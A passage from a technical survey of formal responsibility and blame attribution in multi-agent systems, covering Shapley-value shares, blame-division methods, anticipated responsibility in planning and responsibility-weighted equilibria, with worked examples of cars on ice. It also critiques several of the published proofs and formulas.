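If pressure works less well, the group could have done less, but the member's own vote matters more, so her share of the blame rises slightly. A member who voted yes still bears a little of the blame because she could have put pressure on her colleagues. Giving each agent a share improves on Naumov and Tao's definition, which can count a car that braked as a member of a blamed group but has no way to represent that its role was small.

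Each row of the table uses a different member's beliefs or costs, so the sum of the shares in the last column has no meaning. Shares add up to the group's blame only if we judge everyone by the same beliefs and costs. Friedenberg and Halpern note that it is unclear what a group's beliefs would be.

Some philosophers doubt that a group's blame can always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss David Cooper's comparison with a stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a specific contribution by each. Cooper would presumably reject the requirement that the shares add up to the total. The law does not always divide damages either. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full amount from any one of the liable parties, who must then seek contributions from the others. The Shapley value could still help settle those contributions. Friedenberg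 and Halpern cite work by Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez, who found that the Shapley value agreed well with some earlier case law where each party's act affected how much damage the next one did.

### Dividing responsibility for the crash

Mu and Najib also use the Shapley value, but they leave out beliefs and costs and apply it directly to strategies in a stochastic game. A group's value is the probability of the outcome when its members keep to the strategies they actually followed and everyone else acts to make the outcome as unlikely as possible.

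Suppose neither car brakes at the icy junction. There are four groups to consider:

- If we hold both cars to driving on, a crash is certain, so the value is 1.
- If we hold only car 1 to driving on, car 2 brakes and the value is 0.6.
- If we hold only car 2 to driving on, car 1 brakes and the value is 0.2.
- If we hold neither car to its strategy, both brake and the value is 0.12.

We start with both cars braking and switch them to driving on, one at a time. If car 1 switches first, it raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6, and car 2 then raises it to 1. If car 2 switches first, it raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.2, and car 1 then raises it to 1.

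| Order | Added by car 1 | Added by car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, then car 2 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Car 2, then car 1 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Car 1's share is 0.64 and car 2's is 0.24. They add up to 0.88, which Mu and Najib call the attributable value. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that both cars would have slid even if they had braked, and neither car bears responsibility for it.

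The same method works for strategies that brake with some probability. If car 1 brakes with probability x₁ and car 2 with probability x₂, the shares are

car 1: 0.4(1 − x₁)(1.6 − 0.4x₂)

car 2: 0.2(1 − x₂)(1.2 − 0.8x₁).

A car that always brakes has a share of 0. In the equilibrium, car 2 therefore bears the whole attributable value of 0.08, which seems better than holding the pair responsible.

Car 2's share of 0.24 when neither car brakes matches its figure under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure if it thought car 1 equally likely to brake or to drive on. Given that belief, braking would have lowered the probability of a crash by 0.24. The figures match because the Shapley value gives equal weight to the two orders in which the cars can switch from braking to driving on. In one order car 1 is still braking when car 2 switches, and in the other it is already driving on. With two agents,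 the Shapley value therefore gives each agent the share it would have if it had thought the other equally likely to do its best or to do what it actually did. The agent's real beliefs don't affect its share, so car 2's is 0.24 whether it had good reason to expect car 1 to brake or knew that it would not.

Mu and Najib also assume that the agents outside a group could have coordinated perfectly and without effort. If all 100 fishermen overfish, each bears 1/100 of the responsibility, even if no two of them speak the same language.

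### Better brakes and larger shares

Car 1 and car 2 both drove on, but car 1's share of the responsibility is more than twice as large. Mu and Najib attribute this to car 1's greater ability to stop. Braking would have stopped car 1 with probability 0.8 and car 2 with probability 0.4, so car 1 gave up a better chance of stopping. They find this result intuitive, and add that if car 2 could stop with certainty, it would seem reasonable to assign it more of the responsibility.

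The drawback is that an agent can reduce its share by being less capable. Suppose car 1's brakes were as poor as car 2's, so that each car slid with probability 0.6. Car 1's share would halve to 0.32, and car 2's would rise from 0.24 to 0.32 even though car 2 had not changed. A manufacturer who wanted its cars to bear less responsibility would have a reason to fit worse brakes.

This is not a serious objection if the model includes the decision that made the brakes poor. Suppose car 1's owner could have maintained the brakes but chose not to, and we count this choice as part of car 1's strategy. The strategy for car 1 that makes a crash least likely then includes maintaining the brakes as well as using them, so the four values return to 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.12, and car 1's share returns to 0.64. If the brakes are poor for reasons outside the owner's control, a smaller share seems fair.

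Whether people judge this way can be tested. Friedenberg and Halpern planned experiments on a closely related question, whether the difference an agent could have made affects how much people blame it. They also suggested looking at penalties in legal cases, but warned that penalties depend on more than blameworthiness.

### Which properties hold

Mu and Najib list six properties they consider desirable and offer a proof of each. Three of the properties hold. The shares add up to the attributable value (efficiency), two agents that add the same amount to every group get the same share (symmetry), and an agent that adds nothing to any group gets 0 (the null player property).

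Efficiency makes these shares add up to a fixed total, which Chockler and Halpern's degrees need not do. If three cars with perfect brakes all drive on and collide, each has a share of 1/3, even though none could have prevented the crash alone. The voters in an 11–0 election each have a share of 1/11, and the six winning voters in a 6–5 election each have 1/6. The drawback is that an agent's share falls when more agents join in, even though its own conduct is no better.

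The other three properties concern outcomes that we describe more broadly:

- Sub-additivity: an agent's share for "A or B" is at most the sum of its shares for A and for B.
- Exact additivity: the two are equal if A and B cannot both happen and the agents could have avoided "A or B".
- Monotonicity: if A implies B, and the agents could have avoided B, an agent's share for B is at least as large as its share for A.

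The following example refutes all three. Agent 1 can release a trolley or hold it back. Agent 2 controls a switch that sends a released trolley either left, where it hits P, or right, where it hits Q. Agent 1 releases the trolley and agent 2 sends it left.

| Outcome | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share |
|---|---|---|
| The trolley hits P | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The trolley hits Q | 0 | 0 |
| The trolley hits P or Q | 1 | 0 |

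Either agent could have prevented the trolley from hitting P, so they share the responsibility for that equally. The trolley did not hit Q, and nobody is responsible for that outcome. But once agent 1 had released the trolley, it was bound to hit one of them, so agent 1 bears all the responsibility for "P or Q". Agent 1's share is therefore 1 for "P or Q", but its shares for P and for Q add up to only 1/2, which violates both sub-additivity and exact additivity. Agent 2's share falls from 1/2 to 0 when we widen the outcome from P to "P or Q", which violates monotonicity.

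The minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the minima, but the published proof of sub-additivity relies on the reverse inequality. The trolley example shows that the reverse can fail. Once the trolley is released, agent 2 can reduce the probability of hitting P to 0 by sending it right, or the probability of hitting Q to 0 by sending it left. Each minimum is 0, but the two probabilities always add up to 1, so the minimum of their sum is 1.

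The proofs of all three properties also rely on the assumption that if every group has a higher value, every agent has a higher share, which is false because a share depends on the differences between group values. For example, every group's value for "P or Q" is at least as high as its value for P, but agent 2 no longer adds anything to the group that contains agent 1.

Despite these failures, the shares themselves look right for the trolley, because agent 2 decided who was hit but not whether anyone was. The failures mean that someone has to choose the description of the outcome carefully. If P were five people and Q one person, a designer who penalised agents for "the trolley hits someone" would give agent 2 no reason to send the trolley towards the one person.

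### Dividing blame in a team

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) compare the Shapley value with four other ways of dividing blame among team members who act over many steps and share a single reward. The blame to divide is the team's inefficiency, the difference between the best expected reward it could have achieved and the expected reward of the strategies it followed. The researchers also calculate how much any group within the team could have improved the expected reward while everyone else's strategies stayed the same.

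- Marginal contribution blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone.
- The Shapley value averages what an agent adds over all orders.
- The Banzhaf index averages what an agent adds over all groups of the other agents, giving every group the same weight.
- Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than the improvement its members could have made.
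- Average participation, which Triantafyllou and colleagues introduce, takes the improvement each group could have made, splits it equally among those members who make a difference to some group, and averages over all groups.

We can apply all five to two crashes by counting a crash as a loss of one point and ignoring everything else. In the first, both cars drive on at the icy junction. In the second, three cars with perfect brakes all drive on.

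| Method | Car 1 on ice | Car 2 on ice | Total, out of 0.88 | Each of the three cars | Total, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 0.48 to 0.8 | the rest | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Average participation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

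Only the Shapley value always assigns exactly the right total blame. Marginal contribution assigns too much when either agent could have greatly improved the result, and none when no agent could have improved it alone. The Banzhaf index can also assign too much. Max-efficient rationality never assigns too much, but it often allows several ways to divide the blame, and it assigns no blame to any of the three cars because none of them could have prevented the crash alone.

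The Shapley value lacks a property that Triantafyllou and colleagues call performance monotonicity, which requires that an agent's blame not rise when it switches to a strategy that gives the team an equal or better result while the others' strategies stay the same. They consider the property important because a method without it can discourage agents from doing what is best for the team. Of the five methods, only marginal contribution fully satisfies it, though average participation satisfies a weaker version.

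No method can combine performance monotonicity with efficiency, symmetry and the null player property. A small example shows why. Two workers have to carry a table out of a house, and it fits only through the front door. They earn 10 points if both go to the front door and nothing otherwise, so if worker 1 goes to the back door, they earn nothing whatever worker 2 does.

1. If worker 2 goes to the front, a change by worker 2 would not help, whatever worker 1 did. Worker 2 therefore gets no blame, and worker 1 gets all 10 points of it.
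2. If worker 2 also goes to the back, the two workers are in the same position, so each gets 5.
3. The team earns nothing in either case, so performance monotonicity requires worker 2's blame to be the same in both. But it is 0 in one and 5 in the other.

Performance monotonicity is not obviously the property to keep. If all 100 fishermen on the lake overfish, none of them could have saved the fish by holding back alone, so the property requires that each get no more blame for overfishing than he would have for holding back.

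Triantafyllou and colleagues used a simulation to test how the accuracy of an agent's beliefs affects its share of the blame. One agent moves through a grid in which some squares carry penalties, and a second agent can override its moves by accepting a penalty. The second agent chose its strategy using a model of the first, and the experimenters varied the model's accuracy. The second agent got the least blame with a correct model when blame was assigned by marginal contribution or average participation, but not when it was assigned by the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index. An agent that wanted to minimise its blame under the Shapley value could therefore do better by acting on a false belief about its partner.

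In a second simulation, four agents moved between two levels of a graph. The team earned a reward at each step if at least m agents chose the lower level, but all four always chose the upper one. When m was 1, marginal contribution assigned too much blame in total. When m was 2, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned none, and the Banzhaf index assigned too much, just as for the three cars. Average participation assigned less blame as m increased, while the Shapley value always assigned the full amount.

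### When the strategies are only estimated

All these calculations require the agents' strategies, including the probabilities of their actions. An investigator assigning blame normally has to estimate these from records of what the agents did. Triantafyllou and colleagues represent the investigator's uncertainty as a set of strategies that the evidence does not rule out, without assigning them probabilities. This set represents the investigator's beliefs about the agents, not the beliefs on which the agents acted.

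Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that no agent should get more blame because of this uncertainty than it would if its strategy were known. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. They compare three ways of estimating the Shapley value:

- Use a single best estimate of the strategies.
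- Use whichever plausible strategies give the team the best result, which ensures that the total blame is not too high.
- Find the lowest share each agent could have under any plausible strategies, separately for each agent, which ensures that no agent's blame is too high.

Suppose an investigator of a crash on the ice knows only that each car brakes with some probability between 0 and 0.5. With an estimate of 0.25 for both, car 1's share of the blame is 0.45 and car 2's is 0.15. If both cars brake half the time, their true shares are 0.28 and 0.08, so the estimate overstates both. The cautious method, which takes the lowest possible shares, gives exactly 0.28 and 0.08. But if neither car ever brakes, the true shares are 0.64 and 0.24, and the cautious method leaves out more than half of each. Here the second way gives the same result as the third, because each car's share falls when either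 car brakes more often.

In the simulations, using a single estimate typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Using the best plausible strategies kept the total blame within bounds but could still assign too much to an individual agent. The lowest-share method never assigned an agent too much, but it assigned less blame in total as the uncertainty grew.

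Triantafyllou and colleagues also made cautious versions of the other four methods. Of these, average participation assigned blame closest to what it would have assigned with full knowledge, though the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when the uncertainty was fairly small. A method that never blamed anyone would be unaffected by uncertainty, but Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that agents may behave worse if they face no penalty for bad behaviour.

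## Foreseeing responsibility when choosing a plan

The definitions so far judge agents by what everyone did. An agent that is still choosing a plan does not know what the others will do, but it can check whether it would be responsible in any possible course of events. Parker and colleagues use this idea to make the definition a guide to choosing plans. In their planning model, an agent anticipates responsibility for an outcome if its plan would make it responsible in at least one case that it considers possible. They also considered requiring responsibility in every such case, but found little use for this stronger condition.

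### Planning at a junction

In this model, rules specify when each action makes a fact true or false, which can depend on what the other agents do at the same time. For example, when neither car has crossed the junction, car 1's move leads to a collision if car 2 moves too. Each agent knows the rules but not the others' plans, so it treats all of those plans as possible. It may also be unsure of the starting state.

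Suppose that at Parker and colleagues' ice-free junction, where car 2 may already have crossed, there are two steps, and a car either moves or waits at each.

| Car 1's plan | Anticipates passive responsibility for a collision | Anticipates active responsibility for never crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Move, move | yes | no |
| Move, wait | yes | no |
| Wait, move | yes | no |
| Wait, wait | no | yes |

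If car 1 moves at once and hits car 2, it is passively responsible, because it could have waited for a step. But waiting for a step and then moving carries the same risk, since car 2 might do the same. Only a car that never moves can be sure of avoiding responsibility for a collision, but it is then actively responsible for not getting across. Moving risks responsibility even though car 2 may already have gone, because one possible starting state in which the cars could collide is enough to create that risk.

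Parker and colleagues prove that an agent always has a plan under which it does not anticipate active responsibility, in the agentive sense, for a given bad outcome. They suggest that this result could be a step towards provably safe agents, but not anticipating such responsibility is a weak requirement. Car 1 meets it for a collision even if it moves at every step, since car 2 might stay where it is.

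Avoiding passive responsibility is more demanding. Suppose an agent has at least one plan that is certain to prevent an avoidable outcome. It then anticipates no passive responsibility for that outcome if and only if it chooses such a plan. Any other plan fails in some possible case where the agent could have prevented the outcome by choosing a plan that was certain to work.

### Coordinating without communication

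Agents that cannot talk to each other can still coordinate by avoiding anticipated responsibility. Parker and colleagues prove that if no agent anticipates passive responsibility for a bad outcome under its plan, the outcome will not happen unless it was inevitable. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the outcome happens although it was avoidable. Then some agent is contributively responsible, which means that it belongs to a group whose plans guaranteed the outcome, while the plans of the group's other members did not.
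2. So there is a possible case in which those other members keep to their plans and the outcome does not happen. Now change only the agent's plan in that case, back to the one it actually followed. The whole group's plans are in place again, so the outcome happens, but the agent could have prevented it.
3. The agent would be passively responsible in this changed case. Since it considers all the others' plans possible, it anticipated passive responsibility, which contradicts the assumption.

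The second step explains why an agent cannot escape responsibility before the event by counting on others to act the same way. If three cars with perfect brakes all drive on and collide, none is passively responsible afterwards, because no car could have prevented the crash by braking alone. Beforehand, though, each car has to consider the case in which only one other car drives on, where braking would prevent the crash. All three therefore anticipate passive responsibility for driving on. If they all avoid it, they all brake and nobody crashes, even though no car could have ruled out a crash on its own.

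The theorem applies only if every agent has a plan free of anticipated responsibility, which is not always true. Suppose two cars meet head-on in a narrow lane, and each must swerve to its own left or its own right. They pass safely if both choose left or both choose right. Whichever side a car chooses, the other might choose the opposite one, and the first car could then have prevented the crash by choosing differently. Both options therefore carry anticipated passive responsibility, so the theorem does not apply. It does apply at the junction, but the responsibility-free plans there keep everyone waiting.

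### Responsibility without an excuse

It seems harsh to hold a car responsible for swerving left when swerving right was just as risky. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) allows for excuses of this kind. The paper replaces fixed plans with strategies that can react to events, and treats everything outside the agent as a single environment. It does not assume that the environment is rational, so the agent has to consider every environment strategy that obeys the known constraints. Outcomes are formulas of LTLf, a temporal logic for finite sequences of events, which can express goals such as "the plant gets water exactly once today".

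De Giacomo and colleagues distinguish attributing responsibility after the event from anticipating it beforehand. Attribution is harder with strategies than with fixed plans, because a record of events shows what the environment did but not what it would have done if the agent had acted differently. Given only the record, they hold the agent responsible if it would be responsible under at least one environment strategy that fits the record. In Frankfurt's example, Black never intervened, and the record would be the same if he had no plan to intervene. Jones is therefore passively responsible under this rule, provided the model allows for a Black who never intervenes.

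One strategy dominates another with respect to avoiding an outcome if it avoids the outcome in every case where the other does. An agent bears inexcusable passive responsibility if the outcome happened and a strategy that dominates the agent's own would have prevented it. The agent then can't use the excuse that the alternative might have turned out worse.

De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that looks after a plant. The robot can water the plant in the morning, in the evening, both or neither, and it may rain at either time. Suppose the plant should get water exactly once. The table shows how often the plant gets water under three strategies. The third is not in their example.

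| Robot's strategy | No rain | Rain in the morning | Rain in the evening | Rain both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Water in the morning | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Water in the evening if the morning was dry | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the robot waters in the morning and it rains in the evening, the plant gets water twice. The robot is passively responsible, because it would have succeeded by never watering. But it has an excuse, since on a dry day never watering would have failed and watering in the morning would have succeeded. If the plant needed water at least once, rather than exactly once, a robot that let it dry out would have no excuse, because watering achieves that goal in any weather.

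The third strategy weakens the robot's excuse for watering in the morning, because it succeeds whenever watering in the morning does and also when it rains only in the morning. De Giacomo and colleagues still conclude that no strategy improves on watering in the morning without sometimes doing worse. This holds only because their environment can react to the agent. The weather might stay dry if the robot waters in the morning but turn to rain in the evening if it does not. If the weather does not depend on what the robot does, the third strategy dominates watering in the morning, and a robot that watered in the morning has no excuse when it rains only in the morning. Excuses are therefore easier to find when the environment is allowed to behave in any way.

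De Giacomo and colleagues call a strategy best-effort if no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. An agent anticipates inexcusable passive responsibility exactly when its strategy is not best-effort. To avoid ordinary passive responsibility, it needs a strategy that does at least as well as every other strategy in every case, and there may not be one. A best-effort strategy always exists, and if any strategy is certain to avoid the outcome, every best-effort strategy is too. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore argue that inexcusable passive responsibility is the most useful of these notions for choosing a strategy.

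However, the coordination result no longer holds under this more lenient standard. In the narrow lane, swerving left and swerving right are both best-effort, since each succeeds in a case where the other fails. The two cars can therefore still crash even if both avoid all inexcusable responsibility.

### Several values at once

At the junction with perfect brakes, car 2 is certain to prevent a crash by braking. If avoiding a crash is all that matters, it therefore has no excuse for a crash after driving on. But car 2 also wants to save time, and driving on saves time if car 1 brakes. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) handles such conflicts by giving the agent a list of values at different levels of priority. It compares outcomes by how many of the most important values they satisfy, and uses less important values only to break ties.

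In an example from Parker and colleagues, a robot called Anna has five equally important cleaning tasks in a shopping centre, and a customer called Ben can help or get in the way. Suppose Anna has time to water the plants or empty the bins, but not both, and does neither. It would be wrong to hold her responsible for leaving both undone, because that would treat her the same as a robot that had time for both. Parker and colleagues therefore hold an agent responsible for a set of results only if a single alternative strategy would have changed all of them. The set must also include anything the alternative would have made worse. If Anna could have done two more tasks only by leaving the windows dirty, the clean windows count in her favour.

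They also define excuses for this setting. Anna has a weak excuse for not following an alternative if there is something Ben might have done that would have made her own strategy turn out better. A strong excuse requires her strategy to win in that case by at least as much as it actually lost. This sounds fairer, but it can lead in a circle. Suppose Anna has three strategies and Ben has three possible responses:

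| Anna's strategy | Tasks done under Ben's response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Under response 1, Y gets three fewer tasks done than X, and its advantage over X is never more than two tasks. Anna therefore has no strong excuse for choosing Y over X. For the same reason, she has none for choosing Z over Y, or X over Z, so every strategy is open to criticism. Parker and colleagues use weak excuses instead.

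To choose between strategies, they use regret, the gap between the result an agent got and the best it could have got given what the others did. They keep regret as a set of values instead of a number, so that an agent can explain its choice in terms of tasks or principles. Because Anna's tasks all count equally, we can simply count them here:

| Strategy | Tasks done if Ben keeps away | Tasks done if Ben gets in the way | Largest regret | Most tasks missed without an excuse |
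|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Strategy A could leave Anna two tasks short of what she would have completed with B, but she would have the excuse that A does better than B if Ben keeps away. C's largest possible regret is smaller than A's, but B dominates C, so Anna has no excuse for the task she misses under C when Ben gets in the way. B is best both at limiting her largest regret and at not leaving her responsible without an excuse.

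Parker and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. A strategy's largest possible passive responsibility equals its largest regret, so minimising one minimises the other. A strategy minimises inexcusable passive responsibility exactly when no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. An agent can always minimise both kinds of responsibility at once. It can start with a strategy that minimises regret and, if another strategy dominates it in this way, switch to that one. The new strategy's regret cannot be larger, because it does at least as well in every case. The agent can repeat this until no other strategy dominates its current one.

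Parker and colleagues describe the result as minimising an agent's "expected degree of responsibility", but they use the worst case, not an average. This can make an agent too cautious. If Ben gets in the way only one time in a hundred, strategy A leaves Anna an average of 0.02 tasks short of the best possible result and strategy B leaves her 0.99 short, but minimising the largest regret still selects B. They acknowledge that another strategy might do much better overall, but their model has no probabilities to define "overall".

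### A one per cent chance and a 99 per cent chance

The same problem arises with the cars on ice. We can treat whether each car would slide as part of the unknown starting state and use the probabilities from Mu and Najib's example only for comparison. Suppose car 2 drives on and ranks avoiding a crash above saving time.

| Car 2's belief that car 1 brakes | Chance of a crash if car 2 drives on | Chance of a crash if car 2 brakes | Does driving on carry anticipated passive responsibility? | Does car 2 have a weak excuse? |
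|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.992 | 0.595 | yes | yes |
| 0.99 | 0.208 | 0.125 | yes | yes |

Car 2 anticipates passive responsibility in both rows, because car 1 might fail to stop when car 2 could have stopped. It also has an excuse in both rows, because car 1 might stop, and car 2 would then save time without a crash. If car 2 brakes, it anticipates no responsibility for a crash in either row, because if it still slides, it could not have prevented the crash.

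By driving on, car 2 raises the chance of a crash by about 0.40 in the first row and 0.08 in the second. Reasoning only about what is possible misses this difference. It also gives too much weight to small chances, because a 1 per cent chance that car 1 drives on is enough to make car 2 responsible, and a 1 per cent chance that car 1 brakes is enough to excuse it. Few drivers would accept such a small chance of braking as an excuse.

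### What an agent ought to do, given its beliefs

*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) uses probabilities to define what an agent ought to do, not how responsible it is. Its models are trees of moments that branch towards the future. Each history, a complete path through the tree, has a value that reflects how good it is for the agents as a whole. An agent's action rules out some histories but usually leaves several open. The agent may also be unable to tell some moments apart, and it assigns probabilities to the moments and histories.

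The logic contains three kinds of duty:

- An agent objectively ought to bring something about if every optimal action at the actual moment does so. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it, here in terms of the values of the histories.
- An agent subjectively ought to bring something about if this also holds when one action has to do at least as well as another at every moment the agent can't tell apart from the actual one.
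- An agent has a belief-based duty to bring something about if every action with the highest expected value does so, at all of those moments.

The expected value of an action is

Σ P(history, given what the agent knows when it takes the action) × (value of the history).

A belief-based duty always concerns something the agent can knowingly bring about, so someone who doesn't know the code can't have a belief-based duty to open the safe.

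Ramírez Abarca and Broersen illustrate the three duties with an example inspired by the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly unless the patient has fasted for at least eight hours. The patient ate an hour before admission, but a mistake on the chart hides this. The anaesthetist is 90 per cent sure that the patient has fasted.

| Anaesthetist's action | Value if the patient has fasted | Value if the patient has eaten | Expected value |
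|---|---|---|---|
| Give the anaesthetic | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She objectively ought to refuse to give the anaesthetic, because the patient has eaten. She has no subjective duty either way, because each action is better in one of the two situations she can't tell apart. Her belief-based duty is to give the anaesthetic, and she knows this. She gives it and the patient dies. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen suggest that she has a good reason to be excused.

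That conclusion depends heavily on the values. In the example, a death is only as bad as a successful preparation for surgery is good, so the anaesthetist ought to go ahead whenever she is more than 50 per cent sure. If a death had a value of −100, she would have to be more than 99 per cent sure, so at 90 per cent her belief-based duty would be to refuse.

Conditioning on what the agent knows can also give strange results, because the agent knows which action it is taking. In a variant of the example, giving the anaesthetic has a value of 2 if the patient has fasted, refusing has a value of 1, and both have a value of 0 if the patient has eaten. Giving it is never worse than refusing, so the anaesthetist subjectively ought to give it. But her probabilities imply that the patient is 90 per cent likely to have fasted if she refuses and only 10 per cent likely if she gives it. Refusing then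 has an expected value of 0.9 and giving it has an expected value of 0.2, so her belief-based duty is to refuse. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use this case to show that the two duties can conflict. But it is hard to see why she should refuse, since nothing she does now can change whether the patient has eaten.

Beliefs that do not depend on the agent's own action give more sensible results. Suppose a crash on the ice counts as a loss of 10 points, and the delay from braking as a loss of 2 points for car 2. If car 2 believes that car 1 brakes with probability q, driving on raises the expected loss from a crash by 10 × 0.4(1 − 0.8q). This is about 4.0 when q is 0.01, so car 2 ought to brake, and about 0.8 when q is 0.99, so it ought to drive on. The duty changes at q = 0.625, where the added expected loss equals the 2 points lost by braking.

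The logic cannot express how responsible car 2 is if it crashes, because it has no operator for responsibility and no degrees of it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen argue for the anaesthetist's excuse outside the formal system. They describe her belief as justified, but the definition of a belief-based duty would give the same result if she had arrived at her 90 per cent confidence by guessing. The patient and the anaesthetist are the only agents in the model, so it cannot represent any responsibility of the nurses who got the chart wrong.

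A duty is also too coarse to measure a degree of responsibility. When q rises from 0.6 to 0.65, car 2's duty switches from braking to driving on, but the amount by which driving on raises the chance of a crash only falls from 0.208 to 0.192.

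## Weighing responsibility against reward in equilibrium

A car that refuses to risk any responsibility for a collision may never cross the junction. An agent can instead treat responsibility as a cost and compare it with what it stands to gain:

utility = expected reward − L × (degree of responsibility).

The weight L determines how many points of reward the agent would give up to avoid one unit of responsibility. Each agent's reward and responsibility depend on what the others do, so both Mu and colleagues and Mu and Najib look for Nash equilibria of the game with these utilities.

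### Two versions of the utility

The two papers measure responsibility differently. Mu and colleagues add an agent's active degree to its passive degree, multiplied by a further weight. They allow any polynomial combination of the result and the reward, the simplest being the reward minus a multiple of the result. Mu and Najib subtract a multiple of the agent's Shapley share from the reward.

The choice of measure matters at the icy junction. Suppose that car 1 always brakes and car 2 brakes with probability x₂. If "avoidable" means only that some course of events avoids a crash, car 2's active degree for crashing by driving on is

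(1 − x₂)/(1 − 0.4x₂).

This degree is 1 if car 2 never brakes and 0 if it always does. Braking lowers car 2's expected reward by 1.92, so any L above 1.92 makes it brake. But the degree would still be 1 for a car that never brakes even if car 1 almost never slid and the chance of a crash were one in a million, because the ratio covers only the crashes that happen. Adding the passive degree changes nothing here, since the passive degree is the same whether or not car 2 brakes. The Shapley share measures how much driving on adds to the probability of a crash, so it gets smaller as the danger decreases.

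Mu and colleagues calculate two equilibria for the game in which two agents try to catch a ball, but neither trades reward against responsibility. For one, they give responsibility a weight of zero and report that agent 1 skips with probability 0.78 and agent 2 with probability 2/3. These values do not satisfy the published equations, because the first equation contains only agent 2's probability, and its solution is 0.78, which they assign to agent 1.

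The other calculation considers only responsibility for dropping the ball or colliding within two rounds. Its solution, in which agent 1 always catches and agent 2 always skips, makes sense. However, the probability of a drop or collision is then 0, so the formula for each agent's degree of responsibility divides zero by zero.

### Stable strategies that meet a requirement

In both papers, an algorithm finds equilibria in two steps. It first treats the probabilities of the agents' actions as unknowns, derives a formula for the probability of the outcome, such as (1 − 0.8x₁)(1 − 0.4x₂) for a crash, and uses the formula to keep only the strategy profiles that satisfy a given requirement. It then selects the Nash equilibria from those profiles.

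Suppose the probability of a crash must be at most 0.15. If car 1 always brakes, a profile passes the first step when car 2 brakes with probability at least 0.625. In the second step, we must check whether either car would gain by switching to any other strategy, including those the first step removed. Otherwise, the profile in which car 2 brakes with probability exactly 0.625 would look stable only because we had not let car 2 consider braking less.

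Mu and Najib use the same formula for the outcome that agents are responsible for and the requirement that their strategies must satisfy. If this is taken literally, penalising agents for crashing would mean searching for equilibria in which the cars crash. A designer would need one formula for the outcome to penalise and another for the requirement.

There may be no equilibrium that meets the requirement. Mu and colleagues leave this case to future work, but suggest "repairing" the system by introducing explicit norms or changing the rewards.

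Both papers find the equilibria by using the fact that an agent whose utility is linear in its own probabilities randomises only between actions it finds equally good. They set the utilities of those actions equal and solve for the probabilities. An agent that strictly prefers one action satisfies no such equation, so a complete search also has to try the cases in which some agents always choose one action, as happens at the junction.

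### The junction at different weights

If car 1 brakes with probability x₁ and car 2 with probability x₂, their shares of responsibility for a crash are 0.4(1 − x₁)(1.6 − 0.4x₂) and 0.2(1 − x₂)(1.2 − 0.8x₁). Combining these with the rewards tells us how much utility each car gains by braking instead of driving on:

car 1: 1 + 2.4(1 − 0.4x₂) + 0.4L(1.6 − 0.4x₂)

car 2: −2 + 0.4(1 − 0.8x₁) + 0.2L(1.2 − 0.8x₁).

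In each expression, the first term is the difference in payoff between the two actions. The second is the reduction in the car's own expected loss from a crash, and the third is the reduction in its penalty.

Every term for car 1 is positive or zero, so it always brakes. When x₁ is 1, car 2's gain from braking is 0.08L − 1.92, which is positive only if L is greater than 24.

| L | Car 2's utility if it drives on | Car 2's utility if it brakes | Car 2's choice | Chance of a crash |
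|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 0.88 | drives on | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.88 | drives on | 0.2 |
| 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 | either | 0.12 to 0.2 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.88 | brakes | 0.12 |

Raising L from 0 to 23 does not change what the cars do, and neither does raising it from 25 to 1,000. A designer who tried only small weights could easily conclude that penalising responsibility does not work.

### The published equilibrium

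Mu and Najib use L = 10 and report an equilibrium in which car 1 brakes with probability 0.42 and car 2 with probability 0.625. These probabilities are correct for the utilities they write down, but those utilities do not follow from the paper's definitions.

The paper's expressions make car 1's share always 0 and car 2's share 0.2x₁ − 0.32x₁x₂. If neither car brakes, both shares are 0, although an earlier example in the paper gives 0.64 and 0.24. If both brake, car 2's share is −0.12, when it should be 0. The error begins with the value for the group of both cars, which should be the probability of a crash. The paper uses 0.2x₁(1 − x₂), which counts only crashes in which car 1 brakes and car 2 drives on. The published formulas for expected reward are also wrong, giving −1.2 and 0 instead of 2.64 and 0.88 when both cars brake.

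We can check the reported equilibrium by putting its values into the correct expressions, using 5/12 for the rounded 0.42:

car 1's gain from braking: 1 + 2.4 × 0.75 + 4 × 1.35 = 8.2

car 2's gain from braking: −2 + 0.27 + 1.73 = 0.

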